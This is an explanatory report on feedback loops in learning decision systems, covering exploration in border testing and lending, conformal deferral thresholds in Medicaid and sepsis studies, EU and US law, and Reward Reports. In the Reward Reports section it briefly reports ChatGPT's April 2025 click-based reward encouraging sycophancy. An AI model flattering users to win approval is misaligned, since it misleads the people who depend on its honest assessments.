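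Eva gave each type of arrival a score that rose with both its estimated infection rate and the uncertainty in that estimate. It tested nearly all high-risk arrivals, and a few people of every other type to detect new outbreaks. Results took up to two days, so the algorithm also accounted for the information expected from tests still at the laboratory.

During the peak season, Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as testing based on each country's reported cases, deaths or positive tests. Its advantage shrank in October, when fewer people arrived and Greece could test a larger share of them. The public figures alone scored 0.50 to 0.52 at identifying countries whose travellers had infection rates above 0.5%, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

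The cases Eva found were counted directly, while the comparisons with alternatives were estimated by importance weighting. This method is safer here than in intensive care because each traveller involved only one decision and Eva tested some travellers of every type. But none of the comparisons is with a version of Eva that skipped the exploratory tests, so they don't show how much exploring helped.

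### Lending below the cut-off

A lender with a fixed cut-off may never learn that the cut-off is too strict. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) proves this for a lender that starts out too strict and whose updates never approve anyone the previous policy refused. Some common learning methods behave this way because they change a policy only after the records show an error, and refusing an applicant never produces a recorded error.

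In an example based on US credit scores, a bank profits if at least 70% of its loans are repaid. It starts by lending only to applicants above a cutoff score, then trains a model on the results. Cutoffs of 650 or more led to essentially useless policies, however much data the bank collected. Those policies did achieve equal approval rates across groups, but approving everyone or no one would also do that.

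Kilbertus and colleagues' remedy is to give every kind of applicant some chance of approval. In one version, the model gives each applicant a score s, and the lender approves everyone with s of zero or more. It approves the rest with probability

1/(1 + e^(−s))

The chance is 27% at s = −1 and 5% at s = −3. When the lender updates its policy, it uses importance weighting to correct for these unequal chances.

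They tested this on the COMPAS data, with release from custody in place of a loan. The cut-off policy did slightly better at first, but after about 100 of the 200 rounds the exploring policies had accumulated more benefit for the decision-maker. The exploring policies also had smaller gaps in release rates between white and other defendants. The randomness itself may explain some of that difference, because it makes release depend less on a person's record. In Lee and colleagues' lending simulations, a form of exploration was also usually the most profitable method.

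### Who pays for the learning?

Exploration can give two people with the same file different decisions. This is hardest to defend when someone's liberty is at stake, and Kilbertus and colleagues say releasing defendants by coin flip would be unacceptable. The lending version above is milder because chance can only turn a refusal into an approval. A fixed rule, such as approving every tenth applicant below the cut-off, would remove the randomness but not the unequal treatment.

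A strict cut-off also separates nearly identical people, often because of noise in their scores. The fairness rule that Joseph and colleagues proposed in 2016 requires choosing randomly between applicants until evidence distinguishes them. The objection therefore seems weak where the evidence can't separate two people, and stronger where it can.

Harm to borrowers is a more serious problem. Kilbertus and colleagues count only the lender's profit. In Liu, Dean and colleagues' lending model, a loan raises a borrower's expected credit score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. At a 50% chance, the score falls by 37.5 points on average. A lender with a 70% cut-off explores by making trial loans to people below it, so if its estimates are right, nearly all of these loans lower the borrower's expected score. The loans help borrowers whose chances the lender has underestimated, but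 it can't identify them beforehand. Smaller loans would limit the harm.

Exploration also concentrates on people with few comparable records, who often belong to small or long-excluded groups. A job applicant mostly gains an extra opportunity, but a traveller tested at the Greek border had to self-isolate for 24 to 48 hours while waiting for a result. That burden fell on the person tested, while later travellers of the same type benefited from the better estimate. None of these studies measured how such burdens were distributed across groups. A designer could cap each group's share of risky trials, though a low cap would slow learning about the groups with the least data.

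### What conformal prediction guarantees

A system that can decline to decide needs a rule for when it is too uncertain. Conformal prediction provides one by giving each prediction a range with a known error rate.

Suppose a model predicts how long patients will stay in hospital. The developer checks it on 99 patients who were not in the training data and sorts its errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 3 days, every new prediction gets a range of 3 days either side. A new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general,

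Pr(the range contains the true value) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate the developer chooses, here 10%. This coverage guarantee holds even for a poor model, whose ranges will simply be wide. It does require new patients to resemble the 99, and a policy that changes how doctors treat patients could break that condition. For a yes-or-no question such as whether an applicant will repay, the method returns a set of answers, and the system can defer when the set contains both.

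The guarantee applies to average coverage across all patients. If the ranges cover 95% of 900 majority patients and 45% of 100 minority patients, overall coverage is (855 + 45)/1,000, which is exactly the guaranteed 90%.

Repeating the procedure within each group fixes this by giving each group its own threshold. The majority might keep its 3-day margin while the minority gets 8 days, with 90% coverage for both. The minority's ranges are accurate but less useful, and a system that defers on wide ranges will defer more of that group's cases. Small groups also make the threshold unreliable. With 20 patients to calibrate on, actual coverage typically misses 90% by about 6 points, compared with 2 points for 200 patients.

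### Thresholds for Medicaid patients

Two 2025 methods from Waymark, the company behind the Medicaid study described earlier, use a calibrated threshold. *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* applies one threshold to everyone. For each of 2.77 million care decisions about 168,126 patients, a model estimates the risk of an emergency visit or hospital admission soon afterward. The method sets aside roughly the riskiest tenth of the decisions and trains a policy on the rest.

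Such events followed 1.82% of all decisions but only 1.15% of those the method kept, which the paper presents as a 37% relative reduction. The rate was lower because the method removed the patients most likely to need help, so the reduction doesn't mean that anyone avoided a hospital visit. The 12% of decisions set aside must have had an event rate of about 6.7%, and they account for about 44% of all the events.

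The guarantee is also weaker than the term "conformal" suggests. The parameter α sets the share of decisions to exclude, not the chance of harm. The risk model's input includes the patient's situation but not the action, so the model can't distinguish a safe action from a dangerous one for the same patient.

*Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) screens decisions using a separate threshold for each group. One version keeps the same share of every group's decisions. Across racial groups, it kept 87.5 to 88.1%, with event rates of 1.1 to 1.2%. The other version keeps as many decisions as possible while capping each group's event rate. The cap was 2 percentage points above a target of about 1.1%. This put it at roughly 3%, higher than the event rate with no screening, so this version kept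 more than 99% of decisions.

Neither version had better estimated outcomes than imitating the care teams. Groups with fewer than 200 calibration records use the shared threshold, so the smallest groups get no adjustment of their own.

### A range of treatments for sepsis

A system can also rule out some actions and leave the choice among the rest to a clinician. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) does this using records of 21,189 intensive-care stays. For each of 200 patient states, it estimates the value of 30 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, then repeats the estimates on resampled data to see how much they vary. The system rejects doses whose estimated value is significantly below the best one, accepts the others, and separately marks doses that doctors never tried in that state.

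The system rejected 69.9% of the doses that clinicians had given, but doctors are unlikely to have been wrong that often. Resampling captures chance variation but not confounding, and Liu and colleagues found that learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment because sicker patients receive more of it. They reduced this bias by redefining the states so that patients in the same state had received similar care. The significance test may also reject too many doses. Its description suggests that it treats each resampled estimate as a separate observation, in which case resampling more times would make the system reject more doses.

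### What happens to deferred cases

The value of deferral depends on what happens next. In intensive care, a clinician is already at the bedside, so the patient gets ordinary treatment. In the Medicaid programme, the possible actions include doing nothing when the system finds no safe option. A high-risk patient might then get a call from an experienced nurse or no call, and Basu and colleagues do not report which. For a loan applicant, deferral could mean waiting weeks for a decision by the same officers whose past choices skewed the records.

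Deferral will tend to fall more heavily on groups with less data. The two earlier loan applicants each had an estimated 60% chance of repaying, but one estimate was based on 400 comparable borrowers and the other on 25. A lender that defers whenever the 95% interval extends more than 10 points either side of the estimate would decide the first case and send the second to a human officer.

The best measurement of such a gap comes from multilingual tests by Du, Nguyen and colleagues, in which models had to abstain from far more questions in Tamil than in English to reach the same accuracy. There are no comparable figures on what happens to people whose cases are deferred. An operator could find out by recording the waiting time, final decision and later outcome of each deferred case, separately by group.

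In lending, those records would also help the system learn, provided that the human officer approves some of the deferred applicants.

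## What do law and documentation require of systems that keep learning?

The European Union's AI Act includes a duty to control feedback loops, but that duty won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, the federal regulator of consumer credit has stopped looking for unintended discrimination, but fourteen state attorneys general say the law still forbids it. Neither approach deals well with a system whose learned policy changes after someone has checked it.

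### The EU's rules on data and feedback loops

The AI Act's strictest requirements cover "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, and products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

The European Commission's text of *Article 10* requires the data behind these systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as complete and free of errors as possible. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people the system will affect. Among other things, developers must:

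- set out what they assume the data measure
- look for biases that could cause harm or unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs
- take steps to prevent and reduce those biases
- identify gaps in the data that stand in the way of compliance, and ways to address them.

A lender would therefore have to consider the fact that its records show repayment only for approved loans.

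The Commission's text of *Article 15* requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. Developers must also address any feedback loops that remain. The article does not prescribe a method, so reweighting police records by patrol rates or making trial loans to applicants below a cut-off might both qualify.

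Checking for bias often requires data on ethnicity, religion or health, which EU privacy law restricts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough. They must limit access to the data and delete it when they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The amendment gives the same permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers of other AI, but doesn't oblige them to check for bias.

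The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. EU lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the original date of 2 August 2026 would have raised companies' costs without justification.

Systems already in use before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that launches a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without having to comply. Neither the exemption nor the recital explaining it makes clear whether months of retraining would count as a design change.

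### Unequal effects in US law

Suppose a lender requires every applicant to have three years of credit history and does not mean to exclude anybody. Under this rule, it approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. US lawyers call the unequal effect of such a neutral rule disparate impact.

An unequal effect is not automatically illegal. The lender could argue that it needs the rule to predict defaults, and a challenger could reply that rent payments predict them equally well with a smaller gap. Retraining a learned policy with a limit on the gap is one way to find out whether a less harmful alternative exists and what the lender would give up by using it.

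Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognised disparate impact since 1977. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account from the consumer-advocacy group NCLC, traces the change to Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025. The order directed federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed removing it from Regulation B in November 2025. It published the final rule, largely unchanged, on 22 April 2026, and the rule took effect on 21 July. The bureau had changed its practice by then. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, the bureau told Congress that spring that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

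The executive order argued that liability for unequal outcomes pushes companies to take race into account to avoid lawsuits. The bureau made a narrower argument, quoted in HousingWire, that the credit law does not authorise disparate-impact claims. Winthrop's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* adds that the bureau pointed to the Supreme Court, which has not recognised such claims under every antidiscrimination law. The Court did accept them in 2015 under the Fair Housing Act, the law behind the Meta settlement. NCLC replies that Congress, the courts and regulators have treated the credit law as covering disparate impact for 50 years.

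In September 2026, the attorneys general of fourteen states, including California, New York and Illinois, responded to the wider federal campaign with the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. It argues that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a law passed by Congress or change protections under state law. On this view, rules against intentional discrimination and unjustified disparate impact remain enforceable, including in lending, and people can still bring private lawsuits. The attorneys general also defend the disparate impact test, arguing that it exposes disguised intent and unconscious prejudice and removes unnecessary barriers.

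An agency can't amend a statute, but that doesn't settle what the federal credit statute means. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading. State law can still cover disparate impact, whatever the courts decide about the federal statute.

The dispute matters for learned policies because most of the harms described in earlier sections can occur without intent. If a lender deliberately used a stand-in for race, an investigator might find an email about it. But there would be no such evidence if a policy learned to refuse a group because few of its members had repayment records.

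### Checking a policy that will change

Before releasing a high-risk system, developers must assess it against the AI Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, including hiring and credit, *Article 43* has developers do this themselves, without an outside body. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but changes from continued learning don't count as substantial if the developer planned for them in the first assessment and documented them.

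The protection this gives depends on how precisely the developer described those changes. Suppose a lender's policy has a 5-point gap in approval rates between two groups when it is assessed, and each monthly retraining widens the gap by 1 point. If the lender had planned for a gap of up to 8 points, the fourth update would exceed the limit. If it had planned only for "monthly retraining on recent applications", the gap could reach 17 points within a year without any single update looking large.

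CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, discusses a similar case. A retailer buys a system that ranks job applicants and periodically retrains it on the last twelve months of applications. Retraining may shift the system's performance across demographic groups, and if this counts as a substantial modification, the retailer takes on the developer's legal duties. CERRE says learned changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, but notes that developers can choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment. It recommends that regulators publish criteria for significant changes in bias and, where feasible, numerical thresholds.

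Checking systems one at a time can also miss problems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital's surgical-risk score sets the alarm thresholds in a separate system that monitors patients after operations. An update makes the score more accurate for elderly patients, but the monitoring system was tested on the old scores and may now work less well. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

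Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that Article 15's specific duty on feedback loops covers only systems that keep learning, although a fixed policy can also change the population it serves. For example, a lender that never updates its model can still make refused applicants poorer. Nolte and colleagues argue that such a system may still have to deal with feedback under the article's general accuracy requirement.

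Article 15 also requires systems to perform "consistently" over their lifecycle but doesn't define the word. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variation in a measure such as accuracy could count as consistency. By that definition, a policy that stayed 60% accurate for a small group would count as consistent, but one that improved from 60% to 80% might not.

US practice has a different weakness. Lee and colleagues observe that fair-lending law has traditionally examined a model's inputs, for example to see whether race is among them. Checking inputs reveals less about a learning policy, because its past approvals determine which repayments it learns from. Two lenders could use identical inputs and the same algorithm but learn different policies because one started with a stricter cut-off. If the policy explores, the same application can also get different answers on different days. Lee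 and colleagues warn that this could break some discrimination laws, apart from whether randomised decisions are fair, and call for further legal analysis.

The rules can therefore create conflicting pressures for a lender. Article 10 requires it to address gaps in its data, and the most direct way to fill them is to make trial loans to people it would normally refuse. But choosing those people at random may expose the lender to complaints from equally qualified applicants who were not chosen.

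### Reward Reports

Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, proposed a document called a Reward Report, which developers update as a system changes. It has six sections:

1. basic details of the system and where it operates
2. what it optimises, and why reinforcement learning suits the task
3. how it may affect different people and institutions
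4. how it works technically
5. how the developers tested it
6. how they will maintain it.

A change-log at the end records later revisions.

The proposal separates three kinds of feedback. In lending, control feedback is the policy responding to each applicant's file. Behavioural feedback is the lender retraining the policy on the repayments that follow. Exogenous feedback happens outside the problem the developers modelled, for example when refused applicants turn to more expensive lenders or a discouraged group stops applying. Lambert and colleagues say this last kind is hard to predict, so they want developers to record changes in the system's surroundings as well as in the system itself.

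A Reward Report should also explain the developers' assumptions. A lender that counted only first-year profit would have to say so, and a reader could then ask about borrowers who default in the second year.

There is little evidence that Reward Reports are used in practice. Lambert and colleagues wrote the example reports themselves, covering the MovieLens film recommender, the game-playing system MuZero and a hypothetical system for merging traffic. These examples show that developers can fill in the template, but not that doing so prevents harm. A Reward Report for ChatGPT in April 2025 would have listed the new reward based on users' clicks. Somebody might then have asked what else rewarding clicks would encourage, but the report would not have supplied the missing test for sycophancy.

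### What a lender should record

The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. The July amendment replaced a planned compulsory template with guidance that includes a voluntary template. The Commission must publish this guidance by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

A useful record for a lender would include more than approval and repayment rates. In the invented figures below, the lender approves everyone above a cut-off and makes trial loans to a random 5% of those below it.

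| Loans from one quarter | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved above the cut-off | 5,400 | 440 |
| Of these, repaid | 4,860 (90%) | 396 (90%) |
| Below the cut-off | 3,600 | 560 |
| Trial loans | 180 | 28 |
| Of these, repaid | 108 (60%) | 21 (75%) |

If the trial loans are typical of everyone below the cut-off, about 2,160 people in the larger group and 420 in the smaller one would have repaid but fell below it. The cut-off therefore approves 4,860 of the 7,020 people who would repay in the larger group (69%), but only 396 of 816 in the smaller one (49%). This is a large failure of equal opportunity, and the lender could not have measured it without trial loans. Both groups repay 90% of ordinary loans, so the policy looks equally accurate for each when judged on those loans alone.

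The 28 trial loans in the smaller group are enough to show the gap but not to set a new cut-off. The 95% interval for their repayment rate runs from about 59% to 91%, which puts the 49% figure between 44% and 55%. If the lender needs a 70% repayment rate to break even and the true rate is 75%, it would need nearly 290 trial loans for the interval to exclude 70%, which would take more than two and a half years at 28 a quarter.

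The record should also contain:

- **Every version of the policy**, with its reward, its training data and the reason for the change.
- **Each applicant's chance of approval** at the time of the decision, which importance weighting requires.
- **Results on a fixed set of old applications**, which the lender runs through each new version. If approval rates change on this set, the policy has changed, not the applicants.
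- **Applications, refusals and deferrals by group**, as well as approval rates.
- **Later effects on borrowers**, including those who received trial loans.

Lenders may find it difficult to collect the group figures, because US credit rules generally forbid them to ask about race outside mortgage lending. Many would have to estimate race, which tends to make gaps between groups look smaller than they are.

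The lender should decide in advance when to stop. It could return to the previous version if the gap on the fixed set exceeded the limit in its original assessment, and send cases to human officers if a group had too few recent repayment records. Trial loans need a stopping condition based on borrowers' interests as well as profit. By Liu, Dean and colleagues' figures for how loans affect credit scores, the trial loans in the table lower the larger group's average score by 15 points and raise the smaller group's by about 19. A lender that can't legally treat the groups differently could instead stop trial loans in the score ranges where these loans lower borrowers' scores on average.

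A lender that stops too readily loses the evidence it would get from trial loans. If it checks 20 figures each quarter against 95% intervals, about one will raise a false alarm by chance. The lender could pause immediately for a severe loss but wait for a second bad quarter before acting on a smaller one.
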